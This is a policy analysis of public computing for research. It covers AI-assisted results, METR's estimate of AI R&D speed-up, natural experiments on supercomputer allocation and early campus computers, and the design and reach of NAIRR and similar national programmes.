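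Two months later, a famous problem in theoretical computer science was solved in a very different way. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song 2026), written with Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, gives a method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of links, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had known a random method that fast since the 1990s, but the best proven bound for a non-random one had stayed slightly higher since 2000. In a blog post that November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the three researchers as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

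GPT-6.2 Astra is a public model, so this result didn't require a job at a frontier lab or a private cluster. The two cases point to different kinds of public support. A theorist who can get a good idea from a commercial model needs a subscription or some credits, and time to check the answer. Someone attempting a problem like Navier–Stokes may need millions of dollars' worth of inference and access to a model that no grant can buy. Both cases relied on heavy earlier spending on training compute, so theory now depends on frontier pre-training even when the theorist uses very few chips.

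### Research speed at Anthropic

AI research is harder to automate than mathematical proof because many ideas need large experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how much agents have sped it up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

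METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. This is evidence against σ being near zero, because if it were, adding AI labour would have achieved almost nothing without a matching increase in large experiments. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same with less compute, since training compute may still have been growing at its old rate and the AI assistants also run on chips.

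The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A bottleneck would produce the gap between a twelvefold and a twofold gain, and Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument about software. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI can't speed up the other half, even instant coding can only double the team's output.

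In the formula from the start of this section, twelve times the labour with unchanged compute gives an output of 1.0 when σ is near zero, 1.8 when it is 0.5 and 5.0 when it is 2. A doubling of output therefore looks like moderate complementarity. But if staff overestimated the labour gain and it was really threefold, σ = 2 would give 1.9, so the evidence can't show whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes.

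The measure of progress is also uncertain. Including models from all developers lowers the estimated speed-up to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw no shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would block further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster.

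Cunningham and colleagues propose a cleaner test, in which labs would give randomly chosen teams more compute, more labour or both. They concede that this would be expensive, and suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Doubling may be too small a change to be informative. In the worked example, twice the researchers would raise output to 1.33 times its current level if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times if σ is 2, a difference few managers could detect. With ten times the researchers, the figures would be 1.8 and 4.3.

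## Studies of computing supplied to universities

To predict the effects of a compute policy, a government needs to know how much research output changes when only the compute changes. Surveys and publication records can't isolate this effect, because well-equipped groups usually have other advantages and researchers choose topics that fit their hardware.

A natural experiment avoids these problems by studying a case where something close to chance decided who got more compute. Suppose many laboratories apply for time on a shared machine, and some get less only because they applied in a busy month. If those laboratories then publish fewer papers on average, the lack of compute is the likely reason. There is no need to measure talent, because a busy month affects strong and weak applicants alike. The method works only if the allocation was close to random, so researchers spend most of their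 effort ruling out other explanations.

### Supercomputer time cut by formula

Until 2022, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded XSEDE, a network of supercomputers shared by researchers across the country. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied how XSEDE allocated its computing time from 2015 to 2022.

Researchers could apply every quarter, with a plan that listed the calculations they wanted to run and timings from test runs. A committee of about 60 computational scientists accepted around 70% of applications, and most rejected projects were accepted later. The committee recommended as much computing time as each accepted project needed. Reviewers had instructions to ignore how much time was available and did not see the totals until they had finished their individual reviews.

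The recommendations usually added up to more than the machines could supply. Staff first moved some projects to similar machines with spare time, then cut the awards with a formula:

$$\text{award} = (1-G)\,(R_n + F R_o) \times \text{size factor}$$

*R*<sub>*n*</sub> is the part of the recommended amount that NSF grants support, and *R*<sub>*o*</sub> is the rest. *F* gives the rest a lower priority, and the size factor cuts large awards more than small ones. *G* is the general cut that makes the total fit the supply. With *G* at 0.2, *F* at 0.8 and a size factor of 1, a project that needs 10 million units of time gets 8 million if NSF grants support all of it and 6.4 million if they support none. In a quarter with low demand, when *G* is zero, the NSF-funded project gets all 10 million.

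XSEDE counted time in service units, each roughly one hour on one processor core. On average, projects requested 61.5 million units, the committee recommended 41.7 million, and projects received 35.7 million. One project in ten received 59% or less of its recommended amount, while at least a quarter received all of it.

The formula uses only two facts about a project, its recommended amount and its share of NSF support, and Boudou and McKeon adjusted for both. They also compared projects only with others in the same field that started in the same year. Most of the remaining variation should come from how many other people wanted the same machines, which has nothing to do with how promising a project is. They then estimated

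$$\ln(\text{papers}) = \beta \times \frac{\text{award}}{\text{recommended amount}} + \text{adjustments}$$

for 711 projects, which had produced 6.4 papers each on average. The estimate of *β* was 0.902. A project that received 80% of its recommended amount instead of 70% therefore published *e*<sup>0.0902</sup>, or about 1.09 times, as many papers. The 95% confidence interval for this 9% gain runs from 4% to 15%.

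The study's text gives a higher headline figure of 15%, which doesn't match its results table. The text attributes the 15% to a 10% larger award in one place and to ten percentage points more of the recommended amount in another. These are different, since going from 70% to 80% of the recommended amount makes an award 14% larger. A second version of the analysis, which measures award size directly, implies about 6% more papers for a 10% larger award.

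Even at the smaller figure, a project that got half the time it needed would publish about a third fewer papers. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, that figure corresponds to a weight on compute of about 0.61, three times the 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk estimated for American research organisations in general. A higher weight makes sense here, because people who apply for supercomputer time depend on computing far more than the average researcher.

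### Newer and less popular topics

Boudou and McKeon also used software to tag each paper's abstract with the concepts it covered. According to their tables, giving a project ten percentage points more of its recommended amount of computing led it to study concepts that other XSEDE researchers used about 7% less often. Each paper also covered about 4% more concepts.

The other changes were in the project's most novel paper, which dealt with concepts about five months newer (the text gives four years, but the table implies 0.4 years), and its least-cited paper, which received about 6% fewer citations. Average citations and journal standing did not change detectably.

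A project that publishes more papers will tend to have a lower minimum and a higher maximum even if the papers are no different in kind, just as the lowest of ten dice rolls is lower, on average, than the lowest of five. The study's tables are consistent with this, since projects with larger recommended amounts published more and had lower minimums and higher maximums on most of the measures. The drop in citations for the least-cited paper therefore doesn't show that extra compute produced worse science. The changes in average popularity and breadth are better evidence that compute altered what people worked on.

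### What could bias the XSEDE estimate

Boudou and McKeon found no sign that a project's share was related to the lead researcher's seniority, university, earlier papers or earlier citations. Researchers who had asked for far more than the committee thought they needed did not receive a larger or smaller share.

Renewals are harder to deal with. Boudou and McKeon added up every award a project had received, and new machines ended most of the shortage in 2021. A productive project that started in 2018 and was still renewing in 2021 would therefore have both a higher overall share and more papers, even if extra time had no effect. Adjusting for the total recommended amount removes some of this bias, because long-lived projects have larger totals, but perhaps not all of it. The committee also learned at its joint meeting how much time was available. If members then cut their recommendations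 for weaker projects, the recommended amount would not measure need alone.

The count includes only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers reported to it. If someone who got a small award wrote a paper entirely on another machine, that paper would not be counted, which would exaggerate the effect. This was probably uncommon, because applicants typically said their university's own machines were too small.

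Boudou and McKeon did not publish results by field. Materials research had the most projects (56), followed by biophysics (48) and materials engineering (41). Computer science was not among the 15 most common fields.

### The first campus computers

XSEDE researchers all had some computing time, but in different amounts. The best evidence on the effect of getting a computer at all comes from the 1950s and 1960s. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, used old surveys and archives to build a record of 2,200 computers at 184 US research universities. The first computer arrived in 1951, and all 184 universities had at least one by 1969.

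Similar universities often got computers years apart. New York University got a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. Researchers could rarely use another university's computer. In 1965 Oregon State University complained that it could send data to a computer in Los Angeles for at most an hour and a half a day, and that staff had to travel there to fix their programs.

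Some subjects had much more use for a computer than others. To measure this, Aldighieri and Malpassi counted how often papers from 1940 to 1944 mentioned hand calculation, mechanical calculators or similar methods. Because these papers were written before computers arrived, later events could not influence the measure. Fields that did the most calculation in the early 1940s also tended to use computers most in the early 1960s, so the measure was a good guide to later demand.

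They combined the two kinds of variation in a triple-difference design, which takes three differences in turn. The table uses invented numbers to show how the number of papers per year changed over the same ten years at two universities, one of which installed a computer at the start.

| | Calculation-heavy subfields | Other subfields | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a computer | +50 | +20 | 30 |
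| University without one | +25 | +10 | 15 |

The change over time is the first difference. Subtracting the change in the other subfields removes anything that helped the whole university, such as a generous donor. Subtracting the second university's gap removes anything that helped calculation-heavy subjects everywhere, such as a national increase in physics funding. The remaining 15 papers are the estimated effect of the computer on calculation-heavy subfields, beyond its effect on the others.

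Ten years after a university installed a computer, its calculation-heavy subfields in the physical sciences published about 15% more papers relative to the others, and their papers received about 22% more citations each. In the social sciences, the figures were 10% and 32%. The life and health sciences showed no clear effect. Their researchers had done little calculation before 1945, and the differences between their subfields did not predict later computer use well.

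The triple difference measures only the gap between subfields. To estimate each subfield's total gain, Aldighieri and Malpassi compared universities that had a computer with universities that didn't yet have one, separately for each subfield in the physical and social sciences.

| Gain after a computer arrived | Subfields with little pre-1945 calculation (10th percentile) | Subfields with a lot (90th percentile) |
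|---|---|---|
| Papers | 17% | 31% |
| Citations per paper | 24% | 51% |

The two analyses agree well. The gains in the table imply that calculation-heavy subfields gained about 12% more than other subfields in papers (1.31/1.17) and 22% more in citations per paper (1.51/1.24). The total gains for each group are less reliable than these differences, because the analysis that produced them doesn't compare subfields. If universities tended to buy computers while hiring staff, some of the 17% gain in papers in subfields that calculated little would be due to the hiring.

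The kind of research also changed. Aldighieri and Malpassi used software to sort about 269,000 papers by method. After a computer arrived, the share of papers reporting observations or experiments fell, although their number kept growing, and the shares for simulation and new methods rose. The share for theory also rose, but less clearly. Theory papers published after installation more often mentioned plasma, whose equations physicists had written down long before anyone could solve them.

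### What could bias the campus estimate

A grant that went only to a university's calculation-heavy departments, and arrived at the same time as the computer, could bias the triple-difference estimate. This may have happened at New York University, where the Atomic Energy Commission had reasons to support physics as well as computing. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that universities often bought computers with money that donors and agencies had set aside for equipment, and that such grants would have to match each subject's wartime reliance on calculation to produce the smooth pattern they found. Their reply makes it less likely that grants explain the whole result, but physics and engineering relied heavily on calculation and also attracted a great deal of post-war funding.

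Some of the gain may also reflect losses at other universities. The number of people publishing in calculation-heavy subfields rose at universities with computers, and some of them may have moved from other universities to use the machines. If so, a government that gave every university a computer would see a smaller total increase than the estimates suggest.

The ten-year results also come only from universities that installed their first computer by about 1958. A university that installed one in 1962, for example, has no comparison group ten years later, because every other university had a computer by 1969.

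### Problems waiting for calculation

Aldighieri and Malpassi explain their results as "latent demand", meaning that researchers knew how to solve some problems in principle but the calculations were too long to do. Lewis Fry Richardson, for example, published a full method for calculating the weather in 1922, but nobody made a successful forecast that way until 1950, on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Biochemists could work out molecular structures from X-ray images, but proteins needed too much arithmetic to do by hand. John Kendrew used a Cambridge computer to solve the first protein structure in 1958, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1962.

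The timing supports this explanation. Papers that used computers began to appear soon after installation, and the wider gains followed within a decade. If researchers had first needed to think of uses for the machines, the gains would probably have come more slowly. The papers' references also support the explanation, but only modestly, because the comparisons are correlational. The typical reference in a paper that mentioned computers was slightly newer than in comparable papers, but the oldest reference was 1.3 years older on average. Papers that mentioned computers also cited more "sleeping beauties", papers that researchers had ignored for years before taking them up.

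The XSEDE results fit the same explanation but can't be used to test it, because every applicant had to submit a list of calculations that were ready to run. The large effect that Boudou and McKeon found may apply only to people with such a list.

An area of research is probably compute-sensitive if it has latent demand, meaning that its researchers already know which experiments they would run with more compute. Many of the language researchers in Lee and colleagues' 2021 survey had such experiments in mind. Labs have a similar backlog of architecture ideas that worked in small models and still need testing in large ones. A team building a dataset is more likely to be waiting for people to write or label examples, and a robotics group may be waiting for robots. Having famous unsolved problems is not enough to make an area compute-sensitive. Mathematics had plenty, but extra compute did little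 to solve them until AI models could search for proofs.

### How far the findings apply to AI research

Neither study covers AI, and the machines were different from those used for AI. Only two of XSEDE's ten most-used systems were GPU systems, and they supplied about 6% of the ten systems' computing time. Most AI researchers also don't use supercomputers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) surveyed more than five million AI-related publications and found that about 1% of those from 2024 acknowledged using a supercomputer. The search method missed roughly a third of cases, so the true figure is nearer 1.5%.

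AI researchers can also adapt more easily than many XSEDE users could. A large physical simulation often has to run on one system and can't shrink much without becoming useless, whereas most of CSET's respondents had at least sometimes revised a project to cope with a lack of compute. The same cut in computing would probably reduce AI researchers' output of papers by less, but more of their papers would be about small models or have limited experiments, a loss that neither study's count of papers would measure.

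The size of the increase also matters. The first campus computers replaced hand calculation, and ENIAC was about a thousand times faster than the mechanical machines before it. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had four GPUs, so a public allocation that doubled this would be a much smaller increase. The closest modern equivalent to the first campus computers may be a group gaining access to a very large model it could never load before. The XSEDE evidence applies better to researchers who already have compute and get more, but only up to the amount their project needs. It does not cover the effect of a tenfold increase.

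The XSEDE cuts resemble export controls only a little. Both leave researchers with less computing than they want, but every project in the sample got at least about 30% of its recommended amount overall, and researchers who got a poor award could apply again within months. Export controls may cause a shortage that lasts for years and affects every laboratory in a country at once.

In *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, Apon and Ngo (2014) compared how efficiently departments turned their resources into research at American universities with and without their own supercomputers. Departments at universities with supercomputers were more efficient in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. Computer scientists at the time had much less reason to want a supercomputer than AI researchers do today. The comparison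 was also not a natural experiment, so the differences may partly reflect other advantages of the universities that could afford supercomputers. The result for history suggests this, since few historians use them.

Newer studies have stronger designs but don't separate AI from other fields. In *Powering Innovation*, Wang, Huynh and Tang (2026) tracked universities before and after they gained high-performance computing platforms and found that the universities' research became more efficient. Part of the gain came from attracting leading researchers, which one university can do only if another loses them. Yang compared 283 Chinese cities between 2000 and 2020 and found that national supercomputing centres had a "positive yet limited" effect on the production of new knowledge in and around their cities.

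Nobody appears to have published a natural experiment on GPU clusters or cloud credits. The closest study is Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), *Open Science, Closed Models*, which links the funding acknowledged in 104,226 scientific papers to how each paper used large AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits from a company were less likely to use open-weight models, and no more likely to build on a model than other papers. Papers that acknowledged hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to do both. Credits may steer researchers towards closed models, but researchers who have already chosen a closed model also have more reason to ask for credits. The sample includes only papers that cite a large AI model, so it can't show whether credits lead to more research.

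A public AI programme with more applicants than GPUs could copy the XSEDE design. Reviewers would record what each project needs, a formula or a lottery would decide the cuts, and researchers would later count the papers in each area. However, the programme would have to be large to estimate the effect in each area. Boudou and McKeon's estimate of 0.902 has a standard error of 0.258 and is based on the 523 projects that could be compared with others in the same field and year. If the same data were split evenly among ten research areas, the standard error for each would be about 0.8, nearly as large as the effect.

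## What public AI computing programmes have provided

Public AI programmes publish who received compute, how much they got and what they planned to use it for. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has published these records since 2024. It matches researchers with computing time, data and AI models contributed by government agencies and companies.

### From pilot to permanent service

In 2020 Congress directed NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force on a shared national service for AI research, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 the task force's final report proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress still had not authorised a full-scale version by September 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. NAIRR exists because President Biden ordered NSF in October 2023 to launch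 a pilot within 90 days, according to Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024.

The pilot relied mostly on in-kind contributions. Agencies gave time on supercomputers they already had, and companies gave credits, software and staff time. According to NSF, Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on DGX Cloud. Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social impact, and Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to Claude. By January 2026, 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits were taking part.

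NAIRR pilot awards do not cover salaries or student stipends. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) states that the pilot "does not fund end-user research", so recipients pay their teams from grants they already hold. This does not suit CSET's respondents, who preferred grants, and it excludes people who have an idea but nobody to work on it.

The NAIRR pilot grew quickly. NSF had approved about 350 projects by April 2025 (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*), and by mid-2026 NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators. NSF had planned to end the pilot in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

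On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*. This matches the budget that Apon (2026) presented for NSF in January in *Resources and Funding Opportunities for Research and Education*. The centre will run the application portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. If it spent its $7 million a year on renting chips instead, it could rent only about 400 H100s year-round at $2 an hour each.

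### Supply and demand

CSET's estimate that the pilot's initial machines equalled about 5,000 H100s describes their full capacity, but AI projects got only a small part of their time. CSET also added up the time that the pilot had allocated to AI projects, which came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the machines' combined speed gives

$$\frac{3.2 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}}{3.77 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP/s}} \approx 850{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 10\ \text{days}$$

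The first NAIRR projects together received as much computing as 5,000 H100s could do in ten days at peak speed. The true figure was somewhat higher because CSET left out time that NAIRR had not yet assigned to a particular machine.

Most of the capacity was also about to disappear, because the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee made up 87.5% of it and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024. The remaining machines equalled roughly 600 H100s. NSF has since added newer machines. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, along with nearly 900 A100s. NAIRR users share at least some of these machines with scientists in other fields.

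Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the pilot's first annual meeting, in February 2025, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. That is more than twice the roughly 44 million that 5,000 H100s could supply in a year if they were used for nothing else. The pilot had received a little over 600 requests by the meeting or soon after, so the average request was around 160,000 GPU-hours. A typical request was probably much smaller, with a few very large ones pulling up the average, as happens with GPU numbers in published papers.

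These totals are a weak guide to need, because applicants don't pay for what they request and some may ask for extra in case the reviewers cut it. But NSF approved only a little over half of the requests it had received by April 2025, and the gap between hours requested and hours available is too wide for padding alone to explain.

### How large an award is

Nvidia has offered NAIRR projects at least four DGX nodes for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of Nvidia's own post. A DGX node is a server with eight GPUs, so the minimum comes to

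$$4 \times 8 \times 720\ \text{hours} = 23{,}040\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

The table sets this beside other amounts of computing. The chips differ, so the comparison is approximate.

| Use or award | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Four GPUs running throughout the median foundation-model project (123 days) | 12,000 |
| Nvidia's minimum offer to a NAIRR project | 23,000 |
| Largest single run in Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning | 100,000 |
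| Average NAIRR request by early 2025 | about 160,000 |
| Voltage Park's donation to the whole pilot | 1,000,000 |
| Training of DeepSeek-V3, as its developer reported | 2,788,000 |

Nvidia's minimum offer is about 0.8% of the DeepSeek figure, but nearly twice what a typical four-GPU paper could use. It would be enough for a medium-sized test of a reinforcement learning recipe (16,000 GPU-hours) but not a large one. The 32 GPUs, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could also hold a model with 530 billion parameters, which is too large for a typical academic machine to load.

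Voltage Park, a cloud company, describes its donation of a million H100-hours to the NAIRR pilot in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). This is large by academic standards, but it equals only about 114 H100 chips running for a year. Even if the pilot had given it all to one team, the team would not have had enough computing time for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

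### How NAIRR chooses projects

A researcher who wants a full award submits a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess it in a round held roughly every month. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the accepted projects to machines. It may change the amount or offer a different machine if the reviewers suggested it or if too little machine time is available. Applicants hear the decision within three months. Successful applicants must use their allocation within a year, and they must publish their results.

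Reviewers look for a project that is ready to start, a team that has done similar work and a calculation that supports the amount requested. Among past applications, Michael and Middelkoop criticise a request for 18,000 hours on four-GPU machines because the applicants' earlier experiments had needed only about 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours and the application did not explain the increase. They praise a request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on Intel AI chips, because it lists 200 planned training runs and the measured compute use of one. In another good example, the applicants requested no chip time, only about $16,000 of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o to run a public data service.

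These rules suit researchers who already know what they would compute. Latent demand of this kind made the first campus computers so productive. The rules suit exploratory work less well. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, observe that the AI research with the greatest need for compute is often the hardest to plan, because researchers discover what a method needs as the experiments proceed. Someone searching for a new architecture can't list 200 runs in advance. NAIRR's start-up awards partly address this problem. An applicant fills in a short form, hears within two weeks and gets up to three months on one machine to test code and measure how much computing it needs.

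### Which research areas NAIRR reaches

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on language-model safety and privacy as well as projects to map permafrost, build a model for aquatic sciences and identify farm pests, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. By September 2025 NAIRR listed six broader priorities. One combined interpretability, security and trust with methods for scientific discovery. The others were automation, sensitive data, combining AI with simulation, open-source models and tools, and training people.

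NSF charts its allocations by science category, which doesn't separate types of AI research. A new neural network design for proteins and a routine application of an old one would both count as biology. The projects that NSF describes publicly give a rougher but more useful picture. NSF presentations by Antypas and Apon, Bates's article and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlight 15 different research projects, not counting university courses and demonstrations of secure computing.

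| Main purpose | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applying AI to science, medicine or public services | 9 | Water flow across the US, battery materials, cancer treatment plans, tracking wildfires with drones |
| Security and misuse | 3 | Hidden instructions in coding assistants, fake audio, backdoors in trained models |
| Interpretability | 1 | Shared access to the insides of large models |
| Compression | 1 | Whether compressed language models remain accurate and reliable |
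| Robotics and reinforcement learning | 1 | A simulated world in which AI systems tie and untie knots |

NSF chose these projects to make a good impression, so they may overrepresent subjects such as farm pests and cancer treatment, which are easier to explain to Congress than optimisers. But the pattern matches the official priorities, and none of the 15 projects aims to pre-train a large general-purpose language model. The pilot therefore seems to help mostly researchers who use AI in another subject, along with a smaller group who study the weaknesses of existing models.

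Some NAIRR awards support work that uses AI in other sciences, such as forecasting water flow. This work is valuable, but it doesn't necessarily improve AI methods. The total number of awards therefore overstates the government's effort to speed up AI research, but it is a fair measure of its effort to spread the benefits of AI across the sciences.

### Programmes in other countries

The UK built its AI Research Resource around two new supercomputers. The larger, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a CPU. The smaller, Dawn in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the system's capacity twentyfold by 2030. Because the state owns the hardware, a donor can't withdraw it, but the system will become outdated unless the government keeps buying new chips.

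The EU's AI Factories are centres that combine supercomputers with training and technical help. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, had selected 19 by late 2025. Companies and researchers apply through separate routes, and start-ups and small firms get free computing time. The table gives the rules as of 2025, except those for the Chinese vouchers, which are as the Financial Times described them in January 2024.

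| Programme | Main recipients | Size of an award | How it allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | US researchers and teachers | Case by case, for up to a year | Peer review, then a matching committee |
| UK AI Research Resource, quick route | UK researchers | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | Short application |
| EU AI Factories, company routes | Start-ups and small firms | 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners, up to 50,000 for experienced users, more by special application | Light checks for small awards, fuller review for large ones |
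| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | Small and medium-sized companies | C$100,000 to C$5 million | Pays up to two thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and half for foreign ones |
| Chinese city vouchers | AI start-ups | Typically $140,000 to $280,000 | City governments subsidise time in data centres |

Programmes for companies can be much larger per recipient. A Canadian company that received the full C$5 million and paid the remaining third itself would have C$7.5 million to spend (very roughly US$5.4 million). At $2 an hour, that would rent about 2.7 million GPU-hours, close to the number used in the DeepSeek-V3 training run. A Chinese voucher would buy between 70,000 and 140,000 GPU-hours at the same price, though prices in China differ and companies may not be able to get the chips they want because advanced ones are in short supply there. At least 17 Chinese cities had promised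 vouchers by early 2024.

The Canadian and Chinese city programmes mainly lower companies' computing costs and let the companies decide how to use the compute. A company may fine-tune a model for customers or pay for inference rather than do research, and it has little reason to publish. NAIRR requires recipients to publish, so researchers can trace some of its results. Public compute policies meant to produce academic papers will probably reach different research areas from those meant to help start-ups succeed.

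### Compute for safety and interpretability research

NAIRR treats safety research as a priority but doesn't reserve a fixed share for it. OpenAI's $1 million in credits is one of the few partner contributions tied to safety research. It would cover about 60 requests the size of the $16,000 example, or 67 billion output tokens at the GPT-4o price in that example. That is about half of what OpenAI's agents produced in their search for the Navier–Stokes proof. Tests that run a model thousands of times, such as searches for rare dangerous behaviour, could use up the credits quickly.

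Credits for a company's models also give the company some influence. Applicants who want only government resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from its commercial partners, but a team that needs a company's credits to test that company's chatbot can't hide its plans from the company in the same way. A cautious researcher might therefore choose a milder question, although the programme's public documents include no case of a company blocking a critical project.

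The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, used donations rather than public money to give safety researchers free access to a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs. Over a full year, the cluster could supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which is less than DeepSeek-V3's training took and on slower chips. That could still support around 190 projects of 12,000 GPU-hours each, and safety researchers don't have to compete for time with researchers in fields such as biology. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute offered both funding and computing through its Alignment Project, with grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits, which suits researchers who lack staff as well as chips.

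Interpretability research benefits most from sharing computing resources. The National Deep Inference Fabric, built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, keeps large open-weight models loaded on a public cluster and lets researchers send in experiments that read or change a model's internal activity. According to Antypas, NSF wants the service to work with models of up to a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model needs two terabytes of memory, which takes about 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. If 100 groups each loaded a private copy, they would need 2,500 GPUs instead of the 25 needed for one shared copy. That is more than five times the number of GPUs in DeltaAI, the Illinois cluster that the service uses.

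There is a saving only if the groups are willing to use the same few models and don't all want heavy computation at once. The service can host only models whose weights it can obtain, so it doesn't help with private ones. David Bau, who leads the project, told NAIRR's 2025 meeting that the programme should be the basis for a research community rather than "a shopping bag for GPUs", and he has a strong case in interpretability.

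### Old machines, missing staff and established universities

Several of the machines on offer are old. The 2025 list still includes 472 V100s, a chip from 2017, and 360 workstation GPUs in Frontera, a Texas supercomputer that runs mostly on ordinary processors. A researcher would struggle to train a modern language model on either, though both are adequate for a small image classifier. NSF's main response is Horizon, a new supercomputer in Texas that Bates describes as a hundredfold increase in AI capability over Frontera. The multiple is so large partly because Frontera has little AI capability, but Horizon should still be a large improvement. Antypas puts the cost of the facility that includes Horizon at about $457 million, with operation expected in the 2027 financial year.

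Another problem with donated capacity is that the donor can stop providing it. In September 2025 NAIRR listed three of its best-known offers, Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, as "on pause". *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) still listed all three that way in January. NSF regards the partnership as a clear success because companies bring tools that the government doesn't have, and Antypas reported in 2025 that researchers were using 80% of the partners' contributions. These are good reasons to accept donations, but a doctoral student with a four-year project needs capacity that will remain available throughout.

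Researchers also need help, as some of CSET's respondents had predicted. Gil and Jha report that graduate students at many universities spend their time fixing machines and updating software on their groups' own clusters. AI researchers often still prefer these clusters to a national machine, because conference deadlines are frequent and a queue might delay an experiment past one. A faster supercomputer won't attract them if they can't be sure of access in the week before a deadline.

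NSF has paid for some support. In June 2025 it gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center extra money to assign an expert to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine, according to PSC. It also funded staff in San Diego to set up and tune projects on DGX Cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*. Those 30 projects are a small part of the programme, and NAIRR later paused the DGX Cloud service. The operations centre's support team could do more for ordinary users, although it doesn't address the queues.

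The objection about established groups is supported by the clearest data. At the 2025 meeting, NAIRR reported that 69% of requests came from R1 universities (the top US category for research activity), 22% from other universities and 5% from non-profits. The pattern was similar on NSF's shared machines between 2014 and 2023, when R1 universities accounted for about 71% of users and three quarters of computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. NAIRR aimed to widen access, but its first-year applicants came from much the same kinds of institution as existing users of public supercomputers.

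Some concentration is to be expected, because R1 universities also employ a large share of the country's AI researchers. Whether 69% is too high depends on that share, which neither source gives. Smaller institutions may also gain more from each hour of computing time. The American Institute of Physics reported that one researcher at an AI institute at Georgia Tech, a leading university, used up the institute's $1,000 monthly ChatGPT budget in a day after switching to a more advanced model. It also quoted an engineering dean in Michigan who thinks the situation is harder still at less research-intensive universities. NAIRR's 61 classroom projects probably help such universities more than its research awards do. Southern Oregon University, for example, has few computers of its own and used a NAIRR allocation to teach machine learning to undergraduates.

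### What would have happened without the awards

NSF credits the pilot with enabling work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". The records can't confirm this because they don't cover what the same people would have done without an award. One early award gave David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, 5,000 hours on a Texas machine to train models of how proteins interact. A scientist of his standing could probably have found that time elsewhere. NSF's claim is more plausible for the course in Southern Oregon, since the university had little other computing power to use.

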